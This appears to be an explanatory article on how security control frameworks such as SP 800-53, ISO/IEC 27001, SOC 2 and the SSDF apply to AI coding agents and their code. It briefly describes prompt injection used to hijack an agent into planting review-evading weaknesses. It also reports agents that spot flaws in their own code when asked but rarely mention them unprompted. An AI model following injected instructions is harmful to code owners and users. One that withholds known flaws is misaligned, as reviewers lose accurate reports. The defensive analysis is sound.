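# How information-security control frameworks apply to AI-generated code and AI coding tools

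## Security control frameworks and AI coding tools

Information-security control frameworks are published sets of safeguards that organisations adopt to protect their systems and data, and to show customers, regulators and auditors that this protection exists. Most of the safeguards for software development were developed when people wrote all the code. Language models now write part of it, and coding agents (AI tools that edit files, run commands and propose code changes with some autonomy) work in the same projects as human programmers. An organisation that follows one of these frameworks therefore has to work out how its existing commitments apply to AI-generated code (source code, scripts or configuration written wholly or partly by a language model) and to the tools that produce it.

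A control is a safeguard that an organisation commits to operate, such as having a second person approve every code change before release or keeping access logs for one year. The best-known US catalogue of controls is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It similarly defines security controls as the safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. NIST distinguishes controls from requirements. A requirement is an obligation or need, which may come from a law, a contract or the organisation's own risk assessment, and a control is one way to meet it.

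A control family is a group of controls with one purpose, such as access control or supply-chain risk management. A framework is the whole published set of controls. It usually includes rules for choosing among them and sometimes a way to prove to outsiders that they work.

### The main frameworks

NIST's catalogue is usually called SP 800-53. The current fifth revision dates from 2020 and sorts its controls into 20 families. Those most relevant to software development are access control (AC), audit and accountability (AU), configuration management (CM), system and services acquisition (SA), system and information integrity (SI) and supply chain risk management (SR). Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and other organisations may. No organisation needs every control. A companion document, SP 800-53B, provides baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls that an organisation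 then adjusts. NIST keeps adding controls, including three in August 2025 on the format of security logs, finding the root cause of failed software updates, and designing systems to survive attack.

The fixed structure of SP 800-53 controls includes blanks for the organisation to fill in, and these matter a good deal for AI tools. For example, the base control AU-4 requires an organisation to set aside enough storage for audit records to meet its retention requirements, and NIST leaves a bracketed blank for those requirements. An optional enhancement, AU-4(1), adds regular transfer of the records to a separate system, with another blank for how often. Some blanks are open and others offer a list of choices. The organisation's values become part of the control, and assessors judge the organisation against the completed statement.

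ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, the standing arrangement an organisation uses to find its security risks, treat them and check the results. To claim conformity, an organisation must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 (ISO/IEC, 2022). Annex A lists 93 controls in four groups: organisational, people, physical and technological. The organisation selects controls according to its risks and records its reasons for including or excluding each one in a "statement of applicability". *ISO 27001 Annex A 8.28*, a guide by the compliance vendor ISMS.online, places most of the development controls in the technological group, including one on secure coding that was new in the 2022 edition. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives guidance on implementing the controls, which ISO/IEC calls generic. Certification is voluntary, though customers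 often ask for it.

SOC 2 is a type of audit report on a company that provides a service to others, such as payroll or cloud storage. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes general criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, of which only security is required in every report. The company designs its own controls to meet the criteria, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them. Two reports against the same criteria can therefore describe quite different practices, and a customer has to read the list of controls to learn what a company does.

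The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), also from NIST, is narrower than the other three and deals only with how organisations make software. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a public draft, keep its division into four groups of practices:

- Prepare the Organization (PO): people, processes and technology are ready for secure development.
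- Protect the Software (PS): nobody can tamper with the software's components or reach them without authorisation.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW): releases contain as few vulnerabilities as possible.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV): the organisation finds the vulnerabilities that remain, fixes them and prevents similar ones.

In April 2026, NIST's project page for the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) still listed version 1.1, from 2022, as the final version. The SSDF divides each practice into tasks, and each task has optional examples and references to other frameworks. Task PO.2.1, for instance, is to define roles and responsibilities for all parts of the development process. One example is to name a team as the "code owner" of each project, and the references point to four controls in SP 800-53. Many organisations follow several frameworks at once, and these references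 let them count one working practice towards more than one framework.

### From an agent's draft to production

A code change usually passes through the same stages whether a person or an agent wrote it. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a password-reset page to a website. The agent reads the project's files, including any instruction file, which tells coding agents how to behave in that project. It may also fetch material through a connector, a component that links it to another tool or data source, such as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Then it edits files, runs commands and perhaps installs third-party packages. All of this happens before anyone has seen the resulting code, so the controls that matter at this stage concern what the agent can access and what record it leaves.

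When the draft is ready, the agent saves it on a branch, a separate line of work that does not yet affect the shared code. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch. Automated checks run the tests and scan for known kinds of flaw. A reviewer reads the change and approves it or sends it back. This step is based on separation of duties, the rule that no one person can both make and approve a sensitive change.

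After the merge, a build system turns the source code and its third-party packages into software that can run. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in that software, and a provenance record is a verifiable statement of where the software came from and how it was built. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, lists the minimum contents of an SBOM as described by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration: the supplier, name and version of each component, any other unique identifiers, how the components depend on one another, who compiled the list, and when. Booth and colleagues take their definition of provenance from SP 800-53. It covers the origin, development, ownership, location and changes of a component, and may extend to the "personnel and processes" that modified it. An SBOM with all the minimum fields can be complete and correct without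 showing that a model wrote part of the code, because those fields describe components, not authorship. The definition of provenance is broad enough to include a coding agent, at least as a process, but it does not require anyone to record one.

The finished software then goes to a staging environment for final checks and on to production, where users depend on it. The organisation monitors it, and the cycle starts again when someone discovers a new vulnerability.

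None of the frameworks follows this order. SP 800-53 lists its control families alphabetically, and Booth and colleagues state that the order of their practices implies no sequence. The controls can be roughly matched to stages by subject, as follows.

| Stage | What the controls govern | SP 800-53 families | ISO/IEC 27001 Annex A controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts the change | What the agent can read, run and install, and what it logs | AC, AU, CM | Privileged access rights (8.2), access to source code (8.4), logging (8.15) |
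| Tests and scans | Flaws in the code | SA, SI | Secure coding (8.28), security testing (8.29) |
| Review and merge | Who may approve | AC, CM | Segregation of duties (5.3), change management (8.32) |
| Build | Origin and integrity of components | SR, SI | Security in the ICT supply chain (5.21) |
| Release | Passage between environments | CM | Separation of development, test and production environments (8.31) |
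| Operation | Vulnerabilities and attacks after release | RA (risk assessment), SI | Technical vulnerabilities (8.8), monitoring (8.16) |

Security controls on software development are stronger when the programmer, the tester and the reviewer are different people, as they often are in human teams. A single coding agent can write a change and the tests it must pass, comment on the pull request as a reviewer and, if its permissions allow, merge it. Each stage still leaves a record, but one mistaken assumption by the model can affect the code, the tests and the review.

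### The code and the tools that write it

AI coding tools carry two kinds of security risk, which call for different controls. The first is in the code, which may contain a flaw that lets attackers in or depend on a package that nobody has vetted. These problems reach whoever runs the software. Testing, review and supply-chain controls address them, and mostly apply in the same way whether a person or a model made the mistake.

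An AI coding tool poses risks separate from those in the code it writes. A coding agent holds credentials, reads private files and runs commands on a developer's machine or a company server. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the tool reads so that the tool follows them. An agent can leak a password during a task and still deliver good code, or no code at all, so a reviewer who reads only the pull request would not see the leak. The controls that help are those on access, logging, configuration and the choice of suppliers.

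The SSDF already separates development tools from the software they produce, although its tasks do not depend on AI. In the draft by Booth and colleagues, task PO.1.1 is to set security requirements for the organisation's development infrastructure and processes, and task PO.1.2 is to set them for the software it develops. A coding agent falls under PO.1.1 and its output under PO.1.2. Annex A separates the two less clearly. According to ISMS.online's account of the secure-coding control, organisations should configure their development tools to secure all the code they create, so the same control covers both the tool and its output.

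An attacker who takes over an agent by prompt injection may use it to plant a weakness in the code, so a failure of tool controls can also become a code security problem. The reviewer sees what looks like an ordinary change, and an organisation that has put all its effort into code review depends on that reviewer to catch a weakness designed to pass review. Strict agent permissions are not enough either, because an agent can still write a faulty login page while staying within them.

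### Why the frameworks state outcomes

These frameworks give few instructions for AI-generated code. They mostly describe what a secure development process achieves and leave the tools and techniques to the organisation. Booth and colleagues write that the SSDF "does not prescribe how to implement each practice". The frameworks' examples are optional, and any frequency given for a task is illustrative.

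The practices are written in general terms so that they suit both a two-person company and a government department, and apply to both web services and industrial control systems. An organisation whose methods already work well can keep them. NIST gives a similar reason for keeping nearly all of SP 800-53 technology-neutral: organisations can concentrate on the protection they need, whatever equipment they use. General wording also stays useful for longer. A detailed rule about AI coding tools written in 2022 would probably have covered programs that suggest the next line of code, and would have been little help with agents that run commands.

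In the 2020 revision, NIST removed the responsible party from the control statements. Earlier versions specified whether "the organization" or "the information system" had to perform each control, while the current version states only what has to happen. This makes the controls easier to apply to coding agents, because a control that names no actor covers an action regardless of who or what performs it. It also means that the organization has to decide who is responsible for the agent's actions.

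A drawback of this design is that adopters must supply the detail. Booth and colleagues state that they do not define "sensitive data", "qualified person" or "well-secured", and they tell organisations to define such terms themselves. They also leave organisations to define the names of environments, such as "development", "build" and "production", and organisations need to list their environments in order to secure them. A temporary cloud machine on which an agent runs commands may well be missing from a list the company drew up before it used agents.

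The term "qualified person" is harder to interpret. A company may long have taken it to mean a senior engineer with security training. It now has to decide whether an AI review tool can ever qualify, and whether an engineer who is qualified to review a colleague's work is also qualified to review several thousand lines of code that no colleague can explain. The general rule on separation of duties also does not specify whether the author of a change is the agent or the developer who prompted it. If the developer is the author, someone else must approve the change. If the company treats the agent as the author, the developer may approve it, and one person has then both requested and released the change.

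Booth and colleagues say their practices are clear enough to avoid "leaving too much open to interpretation". That is a fair claim for teams of human programmers, because years of shared practice have given most engineers a similar idea of what a code review involves. Shared habits have had much less time to form around coding agents, so the same wording is more open to interpretation when applied to them.

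An organisation that buys a coding agent as a hosted service still has to check that the vendor's controls meet its own requirements. Under SP 800-53, an organisation can inherit a control, meaning that it is protected by a control another party operates. The vendor of a coding agent might, for example, keep the activity logs. But NIST warns organisations not to assume that two controls are the same because they have the same identifier, since each party may have filled in the control's blanks with different values. If the vendor keeps logs for 30 days and the customer has promised its auditor a year, the customer will be in breach of its promise even though both can point to a working control on log retention.

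## How risks are mapped to control families

A mapping is a table that links risks to controls, or one framework's controls to another's. Organisations use mappings to check whether commitments they made before adopting AI coding tools cover what those tools do. Most published tables contain little more than pairs of codes, although the value of each pair depends on the reasoning behind it.

Mapping a risk to controls takes five steps. First, a security team states the risk precisely enough that someone could tell whether it had happened. Second, it finds the controls meant to address that risk, reading each control's text because titles can mislead. Third, it judges how much of the risk each control covers. Fourth, it names the evidence that would show the control working. Fifth, it records the remaining risk and who accepts it.

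*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's mapping method, usually called IR 8477. It advises mappers to record who will use the mapping and why, and to have other experts review a sample before they do the rest. The method compares one document with another, and the paper notes that it has no ready-made way to map a technology's components to threats and countermeasures. To map a risk with this method, a team can rewrite it as a requirement, a statement of what must be true for the risk not to occur, and compare that with each control.

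### What the relationship types mean

The simplest kind of mapping in IR 8477 is a concept crosswalk, which records only that two items are related. The references in the SSDF are of this kind. An organisation can therefore use a reference from an SSDF task to find a related SP 800-53 control, but it still has to check whether carrying out one satisfies the other.

A set theory mapping is more exact. If A is a requirement and B is a control that the organisation already operates, there are five possible relationships:

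- Equal: A and B have the same content, though the wording may differ.
- Subset of: B contains everything in A and more, so operating B meets A in full.
- Superset of: A contains everything in B and more, so B meets only part of A.
- Intersects with: A and B overlap, but each contains something the other lacks.
- No relationship: A and B have nothing in common.

The mapper also states whether the comparison is based on the statements' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the results of carrying them out (functional). Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST statements about managing credentials that are almost identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The statements intersect in wording and are equal in meaning, provided the two words mean the same thing in their own documents. That condition matters for coding agents, since an agent with its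 own account may well count as a user but is not an individual.

The label "intersects with" can hide a gap because it doesn't show how much two items overlap or where. Suppose a requirement is to encrypt private code in transit and send it only to approved recipients, and the existing control is to encrypt and log all transfers. The two intersect because both require encryption. A developer who sends code to an unapproved AI service over an encrypted, logged connection complies fully with the control but violates the rule about approved recipients, which is the part of the requirement that matters most here. Scarfone and colleagues recommend set theory mappings mainly where such pairs are rare, because an expert has to re-examine each pair by hand to determine how one item supports the other.

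Partial overlaps between controls can be common. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 27002:2022* (2026) follows IR 8477 and compares ISO/IEC 27002 with a separate catalogue of controls. It links ISO control 5.14, on information transfer, to 15 controls in that catalogue, 14 of them as "intersects with". One of the 14 covers encryption of data in transit, and another covers the transport of physical media. All 14 have a strength score of 5, so readers cannot use the score to tell a large overlap from a small one. ISO sells its standards, and the table refers readers to a licensed copy for the wording, so readers without one cannot check the overlap.

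NIST (2020) similarly warns that controls paired in its own tables linking SP 800-53 to other frameworks may not be equivalent, because the analysis is partly subjective and the matches are not always one-to-one.

### Private code and secrets sent to a coding assistant

A cloud coding assistant runs its model on the provider's servers, so the model's input has to leave the developer's machine. This input includes the developer's question, the contents of files the tool has opened and the output of commands it has run. A developer may paste in a private algorithm, or an agent looking for the cause of a failed login may open a configuration file that contains the database password.

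*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, lists .env files, command output and session transcripts among the places where credentials become exposed. Many projects keep passwords and keys in .env files, and Soldani rejects the common belief that the agent can't reach them there. Teams usually exclude these files from version control, which keeps them out of the shared code but doesn't stop a tool on the same machine from reading them.

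The risk is that private source code or a working credential reaches an AI service that has no authority to hold it, and someone then misuses it. The corresponding requirement is that private source code may go only to AI services the organisation has approved, on terms it has agreed, and working credentials must not go to any AI service. The two need separate rules because a company can replace a leaked password in minutes but cannot recall leaked code.

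In NIST SP 800-53, AC-4 (information flow enforcement) applies when someone sends a prompt to an AI coding assistant. It requires an organisation to enforce approved authorisations for information moving within a system and between connected systems, based on policies the organisation specifies. A company that specified only rules for its internal network years ago has a working AC-4 control that does not cover prompts. Even an up-to-date rule that allows traffic to the approved assistant still lets through a prompt containing a password, unless another safeguard inspects the content.

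SA-9 (external system services) covers what happens after the data reaches the provider. The organisation must require providers to meet its security requirements and operate the controls it specifies. It must also define how it will oversee providers and monitor their compliance. Limits on how long a provider keeps code, and on training models with it, fall under SA-9. The control does little about a developer who uses a personal account, because the organisation has no agreement covering that account. Both controls therefore intersect with the requirement, and an organisation needs both.

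Three controls in ISO/IEC 27002 are relevant. Control 5.14 calls for rules, procedures or agreements for every kind of information transfer, both inside the organisation and with other parties. Sending a prompt is a transfer, though a policy written for email and file sharing may not mention it. Control 5.23 calls for processes for acquiring, using, managing and leaving cloud services. It resembles SA-9 but explicitly covers leaving a service, when a customer would want the provider to delete stored code. Control 8.12, the closest match, calls for leakage-prevention measures on systems, networks and devices that handle sensitive information. Scanning software can recognise many passwords and keys by their format, but it may miss an unpublished algorithm, which looks like any other code.

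SOC 2 criterion CC6.7 requires a company to restrict the transmission, movement and removal of information to authorised users and processes, and to protect the information in transit. Encryption meets only the second requirement. If a company's control under CC6.7 mentions only encryption, that control gives customers no assurance about which AI services receive their data. CC9.2 requires the company to assess and manage risks from vendors and business partners.

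SSDF practice PS.1 is to protect all forms of code from unauthorised access and tampering. Its first task limits people, tools and services to the access their work requires (least privilege), so it suits a coding assistant well. However, the task concerns access to stored code, so a developer who is allowed to read the code and sends it elsewhere has not clearly broken the rule. PS.1 covers a credential only if someone has left it in the code or configuration.

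The evidence also differs between the two groups of controls. For AC-4, 8.12 and CC6.7, a team could keep its network rules, the tool's settings and the result of a test in which someone puts a fake password in a file and asks the agent to read it. For SA-9, 5.23 and CC9.2, it could keep the contract and the latest vendor review. The test is useful because settings can cover less than they appear to. Soldani found that Claude Code's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, protects credentials only from commands that run inside it. Another setting restricts logins to the company's own Claude organisation but does not check credentials from Anthropic's developer console.

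Copies of the prompts would be more direct evidence, but collecting them puts any secrets they contain into a second system. Prompt logging is off by default in Claude Code, and Soldani advises organisations to keep it off unless they have decided with their privacy staff to turn it on.

Even with these controls, a developer can retype code on a personal device, an attacker can break into the approved provider, and a scanner will miss some secrets. The final entry in the mapping should name the person who accepts these remaining risks and describe the response to a leak. For an exposed credential, Soldani's sequence is to stop, replace the credential, preserve the evidence, investigate, clean up, and then fix the control. If code leaks, the organisation can do little more than ask the provider to delete it.

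### The main risks across four frameworks

The table below matches the main risks to the closest control families, in the short form most organisations use. An invented package is a package name that the model made up and that an attacker may then register.

| Risk | SP 800-53 families | ISO/IEC 27002 controls | SOC 2 criteria | SSDF practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or secrets sent to an outside AI service | AC, SA | 5.14, 5.23, 8.12 | CC6.7, CC9.2 | PS.1 |
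| Insecure code | SA, SI | 8.28, 8.29 | CC7.1, CC8.1 | PW.5, PW.7, PW.8 |
| Unreviewed change | AC, CM | 5.3, 8.32 | CC8.1 | PW.7 |
| Invented package | CM, SR | 5.21, 8.28 | CC6.8 | PW.4 |
| Missing provenance | CM, SR | 5.21 | CC8.1 | PS.3 |
| Compromised tool | SA, SI, SR | 5.19, 5.21, 8.7 | CC6.8, CC9.2 | PO.3, PO.5 |
| Over-privileged agent | AC, AU | 8.2, 8.3, 8.15 | CC6.1, CC6.3 | PO.5, PS.1 |

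Some of these crosswalk entries are much stronger than others. PW.7 covers code review, so it closely fits the risk of an unreviewed change. SOC 2 has no criterion on provenance, and the nearest is CC8.1, which covers authorising, testing and approving changes.

A single family can also include controls that do different things. AC appears in three rows, but the relevant controls are AC-4 (information flow) for leakage, AC-5 (separation of duties) for unreviewed changes, and AC-6 (least privilege) for agents. An organisation can be good at one of these and neglect the others. Scarfone and colleagues say that mapping to the 20 families of SP 800-53 is quicker than mapping to individual controls, but generally less useful. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, instead starts from controls written for AI.

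### Published mappings of supply-chain frameworks

The larger published mappings mostly concern supply-chain security. In *Software Security Mapping Framework*, Lee, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried to connect general rules to specific actions. Over a year, five researchers and two industry experts linked 23 requirements from the Australian government's Information Security Manual to 73 mid-level requirements, mostly from the SSDF. Below these they placed detailed technical requirements from narrower frameworks, which they cut from 131 to 99 to keep the number manageable. They also derived 424 operations, each with a responsible team and a stage of the work.

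The first round of mapping was only 13% complete. Adding more frameworks filled the gaps, and the mapping reached 100% after four rounds. This means every requirement has something linked to it, but the figure does not measure how good the links are.

Lee and colleagues tested their mapping on a critical flaw that a researcher found in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used logging library. They took 24 recommendations from reports on the incident and used the mapping to produce a checklist of 21 items. Some links are close, such as the one from upgrading vulnerable versions to continuous monitoring of open-source components. But the recommendation to disconnect affected machines from the network is linked to an item on security testing, which is a different activity. The mapping also has little on AI-generated code. Two of the 23 top-level requirements mention language models, and both concern applications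 that contain a model.

Williams, Migues and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Software Supply Chain Risk Management Framework (P-SSCRM)*, built a crosswalk of ten government and industry frameworks, including the SSDF. They matched two controls only if they had the same meaning in both directions, a stricter test than overlap, and otherwise gave the new control its own entry. They then circulated the mappings for comment for six months. The first version had 73 controls, and P-SSCRM now has 75.

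This test in principle rules out "intersects with", but some partial matches remain. P-SSCRM's table for NIST's AI supplement to the SSDF lists task PS.3.2 beside both "Deliver provenance" and "Deliver SBOM". PS.3.2 cannot mean the same as both unless those two tasks also mean the same thing.

P-SSCRM reports that OpenSSF Scorecard, a set of automated checks for open-source projects, can detect evidence for only nine of the controls, so people still have to gather much of the evidence by hand.

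### Testing the frameworks against real attacks

A crosswalk can show that frameworks agree with one another without showing that they address what attackers do. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Williams, who led the work on P-SSCRM, used three attacks to test whether they do. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders tampered with a company's build system. In Log4j, attackers exploited an accidental flaw. In the XZ Utils attack, someone spent more than two years contributing to an open-source project, became a maintainer and planted a backdoor.

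The researchers analysed 106 reports on the attacks and identified 114 different attack techniques, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then had to decide which of the 73 P-SSCRM tasks would counter which technique. They produced candidate pairs in four ways:

- chaining together existing mappings, for example from ATT&CK to SP 800-53, then to the SSDF and on to P-SSCRM
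- asking a language model about each pair
- using the countermeasures that ATT&CK already lists
- extracting recommendations and responses from the incident reports

Together these gave 4,366 different pairs. The researchers kept only the 235 that at least three of the four methods had produced. Long chains of mappings alone produced 2,534 candidates, and the small number of pairs kept is a reason to treat such chains with caution. The other 95% were not necessarily mistakes, however. Two of the methods yielded only 548 and 296 candidates, and any pair produced by three methods had to come from at least one of these two, so no more than 844 pairs could have passed.

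Hamer and colleagues then calculated each framework's completeness, which is the percentage of the tasks countering a given attack that the framework includes. The SSDF scored 51% for SolarWinds, 53% for Log4j and 59% for XZ Utils. SP 800-161, NIST's broader guidance on supply-chain risk, scored between 68% and 71%. SLSA, which focuses narrowly on build integrity, scored under 10%. All ten frameworks together reached only 90% to 92%, because three tasks were missing from all of them: supporting the open-source projects an organisation depends on, scanning development and other environments for anomalies, and forming partnerships for incident response.

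The researchers also ranked tasks by multiplying the number of attacks a task helps against by the number of techniques it counters. Role-based access control came first with 90, followed by system monitoring with 87 and boundary protection with 75. These are general security measures, and the SSDF contained none of the top five. NIST's AI supplement, which the study did not score, does include system monitoring, which P-SSCRM links to the supplement's task PO.5.3.

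The percentages show only whether a framework lists a relevant task. The researchers leave it to later studies to test how well those tasks would have worked. All three attacks involved human developers, so the percentages don't estimate how well the frameworks cover AI-generated code. The ranking is still relevant to coding agents, because access control and monitoring are also the main ways to limit what an agent can do and to notice when it goes wrong.

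### A mapping for one tool

The more practical mapping in Soldani's handbook starts from the safeguards available to Claude Code users and links them to 17 external frameworks, including ISO/IEC 27001 and the SSDF. Soldani presents it as a starting point for talking to auditors and warns that the presence of a control does not prove that it works. The table does not specify relationship types, so readers have to test each row.

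One row links "version control and rollback" to SSDF practices PS.1 and PS.2. The link to PS.1 is sound as long as the code repository restricts access, and P-SSCRM also pairs PS.1 with version control. PS.2 is a poor match because it is about giving customers a way to check that the software they received is what the developer published. A digital signature does this, but version control and rollback do not. A company that relied on this row could count PS.2 as met without signing its releases.

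Another row links the review of third-party skills, plugins and MCP servers to PO.3, PS.3 and PW.4. PO.3 covers development tools and fits well. PW.4 covers the vetting of third-party components, which is close, but those components normally become part of the product, unlike a plugin. PS.3 covers storing the organisation's own releases safely and supplying their provenance records and SBOMs, which has almost nothing to do with deciding whether to install someone else's plugin. Soldani's commentary on the table contradicts this row by placing PS.3 with version control and provenance.

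Soldani's handbook marks its Annex A control numbers as unverified because the standard is behind a paywall, though the numbers in these two rows match the titles in the 2022 edition. An earlier check found wrong clause numbers in seven rows for another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. In November 2026 Soldani re-checked the editions of the cited standards and replaced one that was out of date, but did not re-examine the mapping.

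The table also omits ISO controls 5.14 (information transfer) and 8.12 (data leakage), even though the handbook lists exposed credentials and data leaving the organisation as threats. It links credential handling to authentication information (5.17) and cryptography (8.24) instead. Such omissions can happen when a table has one row for each of a tool's features, because a control that no single feature obviously serves can be left out unless someone also checks the table against the risks.

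## Secure coding and testing controls

To keep flaws out of software, security frameworks rely mainly on programmers to write code carefully and on tests to catch their mistakes. The testing controls apply to AI-generated code with few changes, but the secure coding controls are harder to apply because they depend on the organisation being able to train whoever writes the code.

### What the controls require

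Task PW.5.1 of the SSDF is to follow all secure coding practices that suit the programming language and environment and meet the organisation's requirements. Booth and colleagues' examples include checking all inputs, avoiding unsafe functions and handling errors gracefully. PW.8 covers testing code by running it. An organisation first decides whether it needs such tests and which types to use (PW.8.1), then designs and runs them and records any problems (PW.8.2). PO.2.2 is to train everyone who contributes to secure development for their role, and to review their proficiency periodically.

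In ISO/IEC 27002, control 8.25 calls for rules on secure development, 8.28 for secure coding principles, and 8.29 for security testing during development.

SA-11 in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to make its developers, whether employees or suppliers, plan security assessments, carry out tests, keep evidence of the results and correct the flaws. The organisation chooses among unit, integration, system and regression tests, and sets how often and how thoroughly to run them. Static and dynamic analysis are optional enhancements. SA-15 requires a documented development process that identifies the tools in use, including any coding agent, records their settings and manages changes to them.

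### Training when a model writes the code

PO.2.2 applies to "personnel" and assumes that whoever writes the code can take a course, remember it and write better code afterwards. A company that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it, and a correction that a developer makes in one session may be lost by the next unless someone records it where the tool will read it. The task still covers the people who prompt agents and check their work, but not the model that writes the code.

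Lack of knowledge is also only part of the problem. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines 1,186 vulnerabilities in publicly deployed applications that people built mostly by describing what they wanted to an AI tool. It traces them to eight recurring failures of memory, objective or knowledge, in which the agent lost track of a security obligation, put working features first, or never recognised the obligation. A course would mainly help with failures of knowledge.

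Organisations can replace training with instruction files, approved patterns and automatic checks. An instruction file can hold the company's secure coding rules, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Approved patterns are vetted pieces of code, such as a standard login module, that the agent must reuse instead of writing its own. They fit under the SSDF's PW.1.3, on standardised security features, and PW.4.2, on components built in-house. Automatic checks run on every change and can block a merge, whether or not the agent followed its instructions. Booth and colleagues give a similar example under PW.5.1, which suggests development environments that encourage or require secure coding.

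PO.2.2 also gives the example of measuring results to find where training needs to change. The equivalent for a model is measuring how often its code contains flaws.

### How often generated code has flaws

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models tested in four rounds. In the 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. Nearly all the code was free of syntax errors. Veracode sells code scanning and recommends its own products in the same announcement, so it has a commercial interest in a high failure rate.

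Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) used 80 tasks. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), the previous edition also used 80 curated tasks, each of which the model could complete with secure or insecure code. The 56% is therefore a pass rate on tasks that allow a known mistake, and doesn't mean that 44% of all AI-generated code is insecure. Veracode gave the models no security instructions and tested them without the tools that let an agent read a project and run tests. Pass rates ranged from 63% for Python to 30% for Java.

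Academic benchmarks of coding agents use more realistic tasks, and the results are worse. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features of open-source Python projects, with reference solutions averaging 175 lines. Human programmers had written each feature with a vulnerability and fixed it later. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and tested both whether it worked and whether it had the old vulnerability. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working features. It got 57% of the features to work, but only 11.8% both worked and passed the security tests.

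Newer models do much better on these tasks. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs an extended version with 200 tasks and removes solutions that an agent copied or remembered from the original fix. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) had a top security score of 24% in spring 2026. By September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had scored 37.4%, according to Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026). Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026), posted a few days later, reports 36.9% for Fable 5.1 and 34.1% for OpenAI's model.

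| Agent and model | Date of result | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The first row uses the original 186 tasks, so the comparison with the other rows is approximate. All the tasks involve features that a human programmer got wrong at the first attempt, which makes them harder than average. Still, more than half of the working solutions from the best agent in this table were insecure, even though Endor Labs had told the agents to follow security best practices.

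Data from everyday use give lower rates because they include ordinary code. *SWE-chat* (2026) used an automatic scanner to compare real projects before and after each commit, or saved change. Commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents worked together and 0.12 when people worked alone. The projects may differ in other ways, so the agents may not have caused the whole difference. At 0.47 per 1,000 lines, though, an agent that writes 20,000 lines would add nine or ten findings.

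### Whether security instructions help

Putting coding rules in an instruction file may do little to make code from older models more secure. In *Broken by Default* (2026), which used models such as GPT-4o, telling the model to follow security best practices lowered the average vulnerability rate from 64.8% to 60.8%, with almost no effect on memory allocation flaws.

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, found a larger effect with newer agents. He wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had Claude Code and Codex build each one twice, with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph asked for measures such as salted password hashing, secure cookies and protection against SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field. With the paragraph, security scanners reported about 35% fewer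 findings, and serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit the findings, and most of the reduction was in configuration problems such as missing security headers.

The same paragraph roughly doubled the number of third-party packages that the applications declared. Agents treated the requirements as features to build, and often added login or session packages to applications that had no users. Serious advisories about packages rose from 198 to 344. Andročec traced the increase in the JavaScript applications to three packages that bring in outdated build tools. Twelve of these applications used only alternatives without those tools, and had no serious advisories. The other 67 averaged 5.1. The sample of twelve is small and the agents chose the packages themselves, but the result suggests that an instruction file should name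 approved libraries as well as the protection required.

The code already in a project affects what a coding agent writes, as do its instructions. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested five agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on the same C and C++ tasks in two versions of a project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was insecure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

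A general one-sentence reminder about security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the insecure project from 42% to 68%, so it is worth including. But it also raised the score in the secure project to 100%, leaving a 32-point gap between the two projects. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, which a company might naturally include in an instruction file, widened the gap for all five agents. A company with old, insecure code may benefit more from fixing the code that agents copy than from adding more warnings.

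More specific warnings don't necessarily work better. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent which type of weakness to avoid in each task, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share of working solutions fell slightly. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself first, the secure share rose to 14.5%, but the working share fell by seven percentage points.

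Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents to check their own vulnerable code for bugs, and the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. They rarely mentioned it unprompted, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This makes a separate check after the code is written more promising than a longer list of rules. Booth and colleagues already suggest that developers check their own code, though only in addition to review by other people or tools.

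### What automatic tests catch and miss

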